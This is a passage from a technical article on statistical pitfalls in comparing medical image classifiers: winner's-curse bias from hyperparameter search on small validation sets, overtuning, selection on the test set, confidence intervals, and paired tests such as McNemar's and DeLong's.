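Real configurations differ in quality, so part of the gain from a search is genuine. Suppose that their true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of τ, and that each validation score adds an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of *k* scores is on average *m*ₖ√(τ² + σ²) above the mean, where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws. Only a share of that gain reflects better accuracy on new patients:

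real share = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose a researcher tries fifty configurations whose true accuracies have a mean of 85% and a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points. With 100 validation images, the winner appears to be 10.5 points better than an average configuration but is really 4.3 points better. With 1,000 images, it appears 7.2 points better and is really 6.3 points better. A small validation set therefore exaggerates the winner's accuracy and leads the researcher to a worse configuration, although a search on 100 images still beats picking a configuration at random by more than 4 points.

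The exaggeration also adds to the effect of unequal tuning. When validation scores were treated as exact, a CNN tuned with fifty trials led an equally good model tuned with one trial by an average of 6.7 points. With 100 validation images, the average lead grows to 10.5 points, more than half of which is due to luck.

### An upper bound on the luck

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, recommend a quick check on whether luck could explain a lead. If *K* equally good configurations have roughly normal errors with a standard error of σ, the expected excess of the best score is at most

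σ√(2 ln *K*).

The bound has a short proof. Let ε₁, …, ε_K be the errors in the scores and M the largest of them. For any positive number *t*,

e^(*t*E[M]) ≤ E[e^(*t*M)] ≤ E[e^(*t*ε₁)] + … + E[e^(*t*ε_K)] = *K*e^(*t*²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is no bigger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives E[M] ≤ (ln *K*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *K*). For fifty configurations and 100 images, the bound is 10.0 points, compared with an expected value of 8.0 points when the errors are independent.

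*K* is often larger than the number of trials a paper reports. Researchers usually save the network after each epoch and keep the version with the best validation score, and *GeNeX* (2026) points out that each of these checkpoints is another chance to pick a lucky result. A search over fifty configurations with 47 checkpoints each involves 2,350 looks at the validation set, although neighbouring checkpoints are very similar. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers often try different ways of preparing the data without realising that this is also tuning, so they don't report those trials. The bound grows slowly, however, and going from 50 looks to 2,350 raises √(2 ln *K*) from 2.8 to 3.9.

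The proof doesn't require independent errors, but the bound is far too high when the errors are similar, as they usually are when every configuration is scored on the same images. An unusually easy set of images raises all the scores together. This shared error doesn't affect which configuration wins, and it averages out to zero over many validation sets. Choosing the highest score therefore inflates it only through errors that differ between configurations, which come from images that some configurations classify correctly and others don't.

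If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When two models are each 85% accurate and their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on about 25% of images. If that share is only 6%, ρ is about 0.75, and the excess from fifty trials on 100 images falls from 8 points to 4. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that networks trained on ImageNet agree with one another much more than their accuracy alone would predict. It also notes that a search that builds on earlier scores can, in the worst case, produce a bias that grows as √(*K*/*n*), much faster than √(ln *K*/*n*).

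### An inflated score and a worse choice

An inflated validation score and a bad choice of configuration are different problems. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, defined both. They worked with error rates, but the definitions are easier to follow in terms of accuracy. Let *b*ₜ be the configuration with the best validation score after *t* trials, V(*b*ₜ) its validation accuracy and A(*b*ₜ) its true accuracy on new patients. Then

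validation–test gap = V(*b*ₜ) − A(*b*ₜ),

overtuning = max A(*b*ₛ) − A(*b*ₜ), over all *s* ≤ *t*.

The gap is the amount by which the winner's score is too high. Overtuning is the accuracy that the researcher lost by continuing the search after finding a better leader. It can't be negative. Suppose that a search goes as follows, with no other trial taking the lead:

| Trial | Validation accuracy | True accuracy | Takes the lead |
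|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 83% | Yes |
| 7 | 88% | 86% | Yes |
| 12 | 87% | 89% | No |
| 19 | 91% | 85% | Yes |

After seven trials, the gap is 2 points and there is no overtuning. After nineteen, the gap is 6 points and overtuning is 1 point, because the new leader is less accurate than the old one. Trial 12 doesn't count towards overtuning, since it never led. If it is the most accurate configuration tried, the researcher has missed 4 points by not choosing it. Schneider and colleagues call this loss test regret.

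Validation accuracy can exceed test accuracy without overtuning. If the validation images are easier and add 4 points to every configuration's score, the gap is 4 points but the same configuration scores highest. Researchers can keep this gap out of their reported results by measuring the final model on separate test images. This doesn't correct overtuning, because by then they have already chosen the worse model.

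Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed overtuning on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each, which they drew from a known distribution so they could measure the true error. On each dataset, they tuned kernel ridge regression, an older type of classifier, to minimise its error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validated error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the search had begun to fit quirks of the 64 cases.

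Cawley and Talbot traced the problem to the variance of the validation score. When choosing a configuration, low variance matters more than being unbiased, or right on average, which researchers often value. Random variation can put the wrong configuration first, while an error that raises every score equally leaves the order unchanged. They found that the resulting loss of accuracy was often about as large as the differences between learning algorithms, so a badly run search can decide which algorithm looks best.

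### How common overtuning is

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in published results from seven large tuning studies, mostly of models for tabular data such as spreadsheets. They divided the overtuning in each run by the largest improvement in test performance of any leader over the starting configuration. A value of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of its possible gain, and a value above 1 means it ended with a worse model than it began with.

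About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and in 70% the loss was less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10% overtuning was severe, meaning the loss exceeded the possible gain. These percentages exclude about 38.5% of all runs, in which no leader improved on the starting configuration by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so tuning also did little or no good in many runs that don't count as overtuned. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs were overtuned and more than 15% severely so.

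One of the seven studies systematically varied the amount of data and the validation method, which allowed a closer look at the causes of overtuning. It included 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about 47%. Replacing a single validation set with five-fold cross-validation cut them by 25%, and repeating the cross-validation five times with different splits cut them by 38%. The odds were more than three times as high for a neural network as for a regularised linear model.

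For a neural network tuned for accuracy on 500 cases, with a fifth of them held out for validation, Schneider and colleagues' statistical model of these results predicts a gap of about 4.8 points. With five-fold cross-validation, the predicted gap falls to 2.7 points. The predicted test regret falls by less, from 2.3 points to 1.7. The single validation set has 100 cases, as in the example of fifty equal configurations. In that example, independent errors produced an excess of 8 points from a tenth as many trials, so luck seems to have a much smaller effect in real searches than it would if errors were independent.

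Some benchmarks show almost no overfitting to the validation set. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared methods for choosing models and hyperparameters over as many as 200 trials, and found that validation and test results improved together and no method needed to stop early. Tabular results like these are only a rough guide to medical images, where the dataset may be much smaller and the network much larger.

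### Three ways to validate on a small medical dataset

Buturović tested the effect of the validation method directly on medical images. The two medical tasks were detecting pneumonia on chest radiographs and separating malignant or premalignant skin lesions from benign ones. For each task, Buturović drew development samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images and ran searches of fifty trials with three validation methods:

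- With a fixed holdout, every configuration trained on the same 80% of the images and was scored on the same 20%.
- With a reshuffled holdout, each configuration had a new random 80/20 split.
- With five-fold cross-validation, each configuration's score was its average over the five held-out parts.

Buturović then retrained the winning configuration on the whole sample and measured its AUROC on a large test set of 21,348 radiographs or 2,003 skin images. The estimation error was the absolute difference between the configuration's validation AUROC and this test AUROC. Five samples and five random seeds gave 25 paired comparisons at each sample size. The table compares cross-validation with a fixed holdout for ResNet-18, a small CNN pretrained on ImageNet.

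| Development images | Radiographs: estimation error | Radiographs: test AUROC | Skin: estimation error | Skin: test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.116 | +0.051 | −0.109 | +0.007 |
| 300 | −0.030 | +0.012 | −0.041 | +0.005 |
| 1,000 | −0.018 | +0.005 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| 3,000 | −0.012 | +0.002 | −0.017 | +0.003 |

Cross-validation gave the more accurate estimate at every sample size, and the benefit was largest with 100 images. At that size, a fixed holdout has only 20 validation images, of which about five show pneumonia, leaving about 75 diseased-healthy pairs for calculating AUROC. Cross-validation uses all 100 images. The advantage with 300 radiographs is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.008. Results for a vision transformer were similar on the same radiographs.

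Cross-validation improved the performance estimates much more than it improved the chosen models. With 100 skin-lesion images, it reduced estimation error by about 0.11 but raised test AUROC by only 0.007, well within the uncertainty. Selecting with a fixed holdout therefore gave a poor estimate of the chosen model's performance, but the model itself was about as good. The gain of 0.051 with 100 radiographs is large enough to matter. Its main confidence interval ran from 0.014 to 0.088, although one of Buturović's two alternative calculations gave an interval that included zero.

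Besides lucky selection, estimation error includes ordinary sampling error, which can make a validation score too low or too high, and the effect of training the final model on more images than the validated models were trained on. Cross-validation also benefited from five times as many training runs. With equal computing time, it would have had only about ten trials for every fifty with a holdout. The results support cross-validation when a researcher has enough computing time for the extra training, but they don't show which method is best for a fixed amount of computing.

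Reshuffling made the estimates worse in 11 of the 12 medical comparisons with a fixed holdout, probably because configurations no longer share the same images. A configuration can then win because its split was easy, whereas on a fixed holdout that luck would have cancelled out. Schneider and colleagues also found that reshuffling widened the gap by about 0.055 in searches using a single holdout and AUROC. But it reduced test regret by 0.006, perhaps because no single unlucky split could skew the whole search. Buturović found no consistent benefit of this kind for images.

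On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 200 classes, the choice of method made almost no difference. The smallest sample had 2,000 images, and the AUROC was averaged over all classes, which reduces much of the noise.

### Choosing on the test set

If researchers choose a configuration by its score on the test images, the result they report includes any luck in that score. Zhang and Zhao found this mistake in their own work. They had built Orcetra, a program that automatically chooses and tunes models for tabular data, and compared it with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets.

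The comparison favoured Orcetra in two ways. Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best, while its rivals selected theirs using training data. It also checked the time limit only between candidates, so it used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's win rate on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer had a statistically significant lead over either rival.

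Selecting on the test data distorted the results less in this case than unequal computing time did. To measure the effect of selection separately, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches on 104 datasets under both selection rules. Orcetra won 37.5% of the datasets when they selected on the test data and 32.7% when they selected on validation data, a difference of five datasets. They attribute most of the remaining fall in its win rate to computing time.

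The average accuracy gain from peeking was also small, at 0.27 points, whereas the bound σ√(2 ln *K*) was 1.30. Part of the difference arises because the bound is relative to an average candidate, while Zhang and Zhao measured the gain relative to the candidate that validation would have chosen. They attributed most of the difference to the shared test data. On two thirds of the classification datasets, peeking gained nothing because it led to the same score as selecting by validation. On one dataset, it gained 3.25 points.

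Even a small bias can decide a close comparison. Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets was only 0.10 points. Significance testing did not reveal the bias either. The original comparison with FLAML had a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶, because a bias that recurs across hundreds of datasets looks like a consistent advantage.

A typical test set in this comparison had 6,000 rows. With 100 images and the same accuracy, the standard error would be almost eight times as large, so peeking could matter far more in a small medical study. Saboo and colleagues used a test set between these sizes, and appear to have picked the best of their sixty pneumonia models on its approximately 586 images. At an accuracy of 87%, the standard error is 1.4 points and the bound for sixty models is 4.0 points. VGG19 led the next architecture by 0.4 points. Zhang and Zhao advise against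 trusting any lead smaller than the bound, although such a lead can still be real.

Tuning hyperparameters on the test set distorts a ranking less when every model is tuned that way. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image or signal benchmarks and three language tasks. They tried thirty configurations of every architecture per search, then compared selecting configurations on the test set with selecting them on a validation set. Using the test set raised scores by a small but statistically significant amount, but the ranking of architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned the same way. Comparing a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data was unfair, as in Orcetra's case.

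Saboo and colleagues gave each architecture twelve configurations, so test-set selection probably inflated all five scores by similar amounts. This makes the reported accuracies less believable but doesn't necessarily favour VGG19. Unequal numbers of trials would favour the architectures with more configurations. With 100 test images and independent errors, the best of fifty equally accurate configurations would lead the best of ten by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Fregonara and colleagues used datasets of 2,767 to 60,000 examples, much larger than those in many medical studies, so their results may understate the effect on a small medical test set.

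### Is tuning on a small validation set futile?

Because small validation sets mislead researchers so easily, one option is to skip tuning and use all the labelled images for training. In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) quote a warning from Oliver and colleagues that extensive tuning may be "somewhat futile" with so little held-out data, and then test this on medical images.

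Huang and colleagues compared sixteen training methods, most of which learn from both labelled and unlabelled images. The four validation sets were 235 heart ultrasound images, 400 images of kidney cells, 450 images of bowel tissue and 600 photographs of the retina. These sizes are realistic because no validation set was larger than the labelled training set. They gave each method the same number of hours on the same type of processor for a random hyperparameter search, and repeated each search with five random seeds.

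Average test accuracy rose fairly steadily with search time for all sixteen methods, but some of the early improvement would have happened without tuning because the first network was still training. For better evidence of whether tuning helps, Huang and colleagues compared it with copying the best hyperparameters from another dataset, either the kidney images or CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs. Copying needed no validation set, so these models could train on all the labelled images.

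Tuning gave the highest balanced accuracy in 22 of the 33 combinations of method and dataset, despite using fewer images for training. It also avoided the worst failures. In detecting signs of glaucoma on retinal photographs, MixMatch reached 77.1% after tuning and 61.8% with settings copied from the kidney images. Its training failed completely with the CIFAR-10 settings. On heart ultrasound, Mean Teacher reached 93.7% after tuning and 58.3% with the CIFAR-10 settings.

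Copied settings sometimes did better than tuned ones. FlexMatch scored 67.2% on the retinal photographs after tuning and 74.5% with settings from CIFAR-10. But this was the only case in which tuning was more than 4 points worse than the better of the two copied settings. These results fit the calculation of how much of the gain is real. A search on a few hundred images can inflate the selected model's validation score and still find a better model than an untuned guess would. Huang and colleagues also noticed that test accuracy could differ by more than 5 points between neighbouring epochs with similar training losses, so a validation set is useful even for deciding when to stop training.

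This experiment split each dataset into training and validation images only once. Using five random seeds shows how much the search and the training vary, but not how often a different set of 235 or 600 validation images would have led to a bad choice. The results also don't apply to much smaller validation sets. Huang and colleagues note that Oliver and colleagues could tell some methods apart when the validation set was as large as the training set, but not always when it was much smaller.

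FOMO25, a 2025 competition for foundation models that analyse brain MRI scans, provides evidence for the opposite view. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nineteen models on three tasks: detecting infarcts (areas of tissue killed by a loss of blood supply), outlining tumours and estimating a person's age. The teams had only 21 labelled cases for adapting their models to the infarct task. They could also have models scored on 80 validation scans as often as they liked before the final test on 320 others.

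Munk and colleagues grouped the teams by how much tuning they reported. Teams that did none ranked worse on average. On infarct detection, teams that tuned minimally did best, which Munk and colleagues interpret as a sign that this task is prone to overfitting. Teams that tuned substantially did better at outlining tumours and worse at estimating age.

These are correlations among nineteen models across four levels of tuning. Teams that tuned more may also have differed in their network designs, computing power or experience. The categories cover only the hyperparameters for pretraining on unlabelled scans, and leave out the later adaptation to each task and the repeated submissions to the validation set. Overtuning could explain the infarct result, but so could a few strong teams that happened to tune little.

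## How small test sets leave the order of models uncertain

Researchers can tune every model equally, keep the test set out of the hyperparameter search, and still rank the models in the wrong order, because the test set is a sample of patients. A different few hundred patients would give each model a slightly different accuracy. The size of this difference depends mainly on the number of test cases.

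### The uncertainty of one score

If a model classifies 450 of 500 test images correctly, its measured accuracy is 90%. The standard error, calculated as for a validation score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 points. In about 95% of test sets of this size, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the 95% confidence interval is 90% plus or minus 2.6 points.

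This simple version, the Wald interval, works badly with few cases or with scores near 100%. For a model that detects 27 of 30 cancers, it runs from 79% to an impossible 101%. If the model detected all 30, the interval would have no width at all, as though thirty patients had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true value that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from the true value being considered and not from the observed one. With *p̂* for the observed share and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

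[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Correct | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 450 of 500 | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| 3,600 of 4,000 | 89.0% to 90.9% |

All five models in the table scored 90%. For a model that detected 27 of 30 cancers, the interval covers true miss rates from one in four to one in twenty-five.

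### Why rare cases and repeated patients limit precision

A test set of 500 images can contain 30 cancers and 470 healthy cases. If a model detects 27 of the cancers and recognises 423 of the healthy cases, its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 90%. The margin of error is 2.6 points for accuracy and 2.7 for specificity, but the sensitivity could be from 74% to 97%. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, has a margin of about 5.5 points. Another 10,000 healthy images would make the specificity very precise but would not narrow the interval for sensitivity, which depends only on the number of cancers.

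The number of images can also exaggerate how much information a test set contains. Two images of one patient show the same anatomy and often the same disease, so a model that gets one wrong will tend to get the other wrong too. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* uses a standard correction for this, which multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

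where *m* is the average number of observations per patient. ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar one patient's results are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If 500 images come from 100 patients with five images each, and the ICC is 0.5, the variance triples. The 500 images are then worth about 167 independent ones, and the margin for 90% accuracy grows from 2.6 to 4.6 points.

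Medical test sets often contain clusters of related images. The 681 colonoscopy test images in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) form only 273 clusters of related video frames. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that a few dozen slides supply only a few dozen independent observations, however many millions of pixels they contain. Researchers can correct for clustering only if they know which images belong together. The data in *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* did not link images to patients, so its Wilson intervals treat every image as a separate case and are probably too narrow, by an unknown amount.

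### Which intervals work at which sample sizes

Most interval formulas are exact only for very large samples. André and colleagues tested how well they work in small ones. They took the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 medical classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs, and treated that distribution as the whole population, so they knew each model's true score. They then drew thousands of test sets of each size, calculated an interval from each, and counted how often the interval contained the true score. This share, called the interval's coverage, should be 95%.

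They also tested bootstrap intervals, which need no formula for the standard error. In the percentile bootstrap, a program draws *n* cases at random from the *n* test cases, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

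With only ten test cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy had a median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa, a more elaborate bootstrap that is the default in the Python library SciPy. The difference mattered only with fewer than about 25 cases. The Wald interval did poorly, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, was wider than necessary. André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap the most dependable method across different measures.

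Good coverage doesn't make an interval narrow. The intervals with ten cases were typically about 50 points wide, so even a reliable one said little about the model. A useful width takes many more cases:

| Aim | Test cases typically needed |
|---|---|
| About 94% coverage for accuracy | 50 |
| About 94% coverage for balanced accuracy | 150 |
| A width of 10 points for a classification measure | 250 |
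| A width of 5 points for balanced accuracy | 1,000 |
| A width of 5 points for AUROC | More than 1,000 |

Some intervals failed badly, mostly on imbalanced datasets, in which one diagnosis was much rarer than another. With 50 test cases, every severe failure for accuracy was on such a dataset. The experiment assumed that cases were independent, so the sizes in the table are too low for test sets with several images per patient.

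### Two models on the same cases

Now let a second model, B, classify the same 500 images and get 445 right, for an accuracy of 89% against 90% for model A. Their separate intervals overlap almost completely, but this is a poor way to compare them, because a hard set of images lowers both scores together. It is better to look at the results case by case:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 425 | 25 |
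| **A wrong** | 20 | 30 |

The 425 images that both models classify correctly add equally to both scores, and the 30 that both get wrong add nothing to either. A's lead comes entirely from the 45 discordant cases, those that only one model gets right: (25 − 20) / 500 = 1 point. If *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts, the standard error of the lead is

√( [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* ),

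which is 1.3 points here. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.6 to +3.6 points. With two separate test sets of 500 images, the margin would have been 3.8 points instead of 2.6. Using the same cases makes the comparison more precise, but not precise enough to show which model is better.

McNemar's test uses the same idea. If the two models are equally accurate, each discordant case is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often 45 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 20. Its simplest form divides the difference by the square root of the total, (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = 5/√45 = 0.75, and compares the result with a normal distribution. The p-value is 0.46, so equally accurate models would often produce a split at least this uneven. To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, A would have to be right on 30 of the 45 cases and B on 15,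 a lead of 3 percentage points.

The test has several versions, which can lead to different conclusions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often five of them would report a difference where none exists, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal limit of 5%. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities directly, had an average false-alarm rate of only 2.0%, so it misses many real differences. The simple version averaged 4.3% but slightly exceeded the limit in 29% of scenarios. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. It averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In one of their examples, on the response of 161 cancer patients to treatment, the discordant pairs split 16 to 6, giving an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of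 0.035.

In Roy Choudhury's pneumonia results, the fine-tuned ResNet50 made 3 errors on 523 X-rays and the fine-tuned DenseNet121 made 6. McNemar's test compares two models using the discordant cases, which are the images that only one of them got wrong. Here those cases split 6 to 3, 5 to 2, 4 to 1 or 3 to 0, depending on how many errors the models shared. The mid-p value is between 0.13 and 0.34, so the difference isn't significant in any of these cases. With frozen weights, DenseNet121 made 29 errors and ResNet50 made 37, a difference that is significant only if the models shared at least 25 errors. To check this, readers need the number of discordant cases or each model's result on every image, because accuracies alone don't show how many errors the models shared.

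### The paired bootstrap and DeLong's test

McNemar's test compares models' shares of correct answers. For balanced accuracy, F1 or any other measure, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. They repeatedly draw test cases with replacement, score both models on the same draw, and record the difference. The middle 95% of these differences forms a 95% confidence interval for one model's lead over the other. Scoring the models on different draws would lose the precision gained by testing both on the same cases.

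When patients have several images, resampling should draw whole patients, with all their images, rather than single images. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does this for breast images, because drawing single images would ignore the correlation between images of the same patient. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) uses the paired form, which compares models on the same drawn patients, for models that edit chest X-rays. The full model led a simpler version by 1.7 points on one measure, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.8 points from 5,000 draws of patients. Even a small lead can be distinguished from zero if the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same cases.

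For AUROC, the usual choice is DeLong's test. AUROC compares every diseased case with every healthy one, so each case contributes to many pairs. The test first gives every case a value of its own. For a diseased case, this is the share of healthy cases that score lower, and for a healthy case it is the share of diseased cases that score higher. Within each group these values average to the AUROC. With two models, the researcher subtracts one model's value from the other's for each case. If the differences have variance *s*₁² among the *n*₁ diseased cases and *s*₀² among the *n*₀ healthy ones, the standard error of the difference in AUROC is

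√( *s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀ ).

The test statistic is the difference in AUROC divided by this standard error. With 30 diseased cases and 470 healthy ones, the first term will usually be much larger than the second, so the number of diseased cases again limits precision.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) applies DeLong's test to several pretrained networks on a children's pneumonia benchmark with 624 released test X-rays. Most of the differences between the networks were not statistically significant. Saboo and colleagues ranked VGG19 first by two images on a test set of about the same size.

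DeLong's test treats both models as fixed and the test patients as independent draws from the population, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains. It therefore accounts for variation between samples of test patients but not for variation between training runs. Retraining with more random seeds doesn't add test patients, as *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting* (2026) notes for a test set of 38 series of lesion measurements from 26 patients.

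Statistical tests that compare models report differences too often when they ignore correlation between data from the same patient, a result that *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) credits to the statistician Nancy Obuchowski. Cross-validation causes a related problem because its folds share training data. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that DeLong's test falsely reported a difference 21% of the time on the pooled results of ten-fold cross-validation. Paired tests are valid on a single held-out test set. Zeng and colleagues also found that 54% of 1,875 studies comparing models in high-impact journals did not clearly report a test or a confidence interval.

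### The probability that the order is wrong

A p-value of 0.46 means that if the two models were equal, there would be a 46% chance of a split at least this uneven. It is not the chance that they are equal. Readers usually want to know how likely it is, given the split, that B is really at least as good as A. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) calls this the probability of a false claim and calculates it with Bayesian statistics.

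Let *p*₁ be the share of all patients whom only A would classify correctly, and *p*₂ the share whom only B would. A is the better model if *p*₁ is larger. The calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats every possible set of shares as equally plausible before the test. After a test with *b* discordant cases in A's favour and *c* in B's, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one:

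(*p*₁, *p*₂, 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂) ~ Dirichlet(*b* + 1, *c* + 1, *n* − *b* − *c* + 2).

Christodoulou and colleagues draw many random values from this distribution and count how often *p*₁ is no larger than *p*₂. The probability of this can also be calculated directly, because the ratio *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) follows a beta distribution that depends only on *b* and *c*. It equals the chance of at least *b* + 1 heads in *b* + *c* + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a split of 25 to 20, the chance of at least 26 heads in 46 tosses is 0.23.

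Papers rarely report the number of discordant cases, but a reader can calculate it from the two accuracies and the model congruence, which is the share of cases that both models classify correctly. In the example, congruence is 425/500 = 85%. Only A is correct on 90% − 85% = 5% of the 500 cases, or 25, and only B is correct on 89% − 85% = 4%, or 20. The next table keeps discordant cases at 9% of the test set and varies the size of the test set.

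| Test images | Chance that the order is wrong, 1-point lead | Chance that the order is wrong, 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | Below 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | Below 0.001 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |

### The claims in MICCAI 2023 papers

Christodoulou and colleagues applied this calculation to papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. They reviewed 126 papers on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% printed the best method's results in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers reported a significance test. In the classification papers, the median gap in accuracy between the top two methods was 1 percentage point. Among those with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images, and the middle half had between 98 and 4,970.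 The worked example above therefore resembles a typical paper.

Only 43 classification papers gave the accuracies and test set size needed for the calculation. In 86% of these, the probability of a false claim was above 5%, and in 58% it was above 30%. For segmentation, 131 papers gave enough information, and the corresponding figures were 53% and 25%. The segmentation figures were lower despite a median test set of only 62 images, because each scan gets a graded score for how well the outline fits, which carries more information than a right or wrong answer.

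Even in the weakest papers, the reported order is more likely to be right than wrong, because the probability of a false claim can never exceed 50% for the method that came first. These percentages therefore don't mean that 86% of the claims are false. But the 5% limit is lenient. With a flat prior, the probability of a false claim is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value, so a paper can stay below 5% with a mid-p value of 0.09, which most journals would not call significant.

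Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume a value for the congruence, the least certain part of the calculation. They measured it for five networks on twelve medical tasks and used the median, 67%. For models with accuracies of 90% and 89%, congruence can only lie between 79%, where the models never misclassify the same image, and 89%, where A is right whenever B is. With 500 test images, the probability of a false claim falls from 0.31 at 79% congruence to below 0.02 at 89%.

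When the assumed congruence was impossible for a paper, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, which would be 79% for the 90% and 89% pair. At 79%, the two models would never get the same image wrong. This is unlikely for real models, since some images are hard for any network and some have wrong labels, so the method probably overstates the risk for pairs of accurate models. Repeating the analysis with congruences of 47% and 83% led to the same conclusion. But if two accuracies add up to more than 183%, all three assumed values are raised to the same lower limit, so the repeat analyses give those papers the same result as the original.

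The other simplifications probably make the risk look too small. A flat prior doesn't reflect how modest most improvements are. If true differences between competing methods typically have a standard deviation of 1 point around zero, the chance that A is actually the worse method despite its 1-point lead rises from 0.23 to about 0.33. The calculation also leaves out every source of error except the choice of test cases. Unequal tuning, selection on the test set and variation from retraining can each put the wrong method first even on a huge test set. The 86% is a rough figure, but a 1-point lead on 500 images is weak evidence unless the congruence is near the upper limit.

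The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) has turned the method into a free online tool, *Claims Reloaded*. Reviewers can enter the figures from a paper, while researchers can upload each model's results on every test case. Uploading is better because case-by-case results show the models' true congruence.

### How many test cases a comparison needs

Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a test set must be at least eight times the median, or about 4,000 images, to support an observed lead of 1 point. A researcher planning a study needs even more, because a model that is truly 1 point better will often show a smaller lead in the sample. If *d* is the share of discordant cases and δ the true lead, the number of cases that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

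*n* = ( 1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²) )² / δ².

With 9% discordant cases, this gives:

| True lead | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,100 |
| 2 points | 1,800 |
| 3 points | 780 |
| 5 points | 280 |

These are independent cases, so a test set with several images per patient must be larger. The required number grows in proportion to the share of discordant cases. Two versions of one network tend to make the same errors, so comparing them takes fewer cases than comparing two unrelated networks.

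If one model is truly 1 percentage point more accurate than another, a study that tests both on 500 images has about an 11% chance of finding a significant lead for the better one. A lead must be nearly 3 points to reach significance, so the significant leads will greatly overstate the true difference. If small studies reported only significant wins, the literature would therefore exaggerate the gains from new models.

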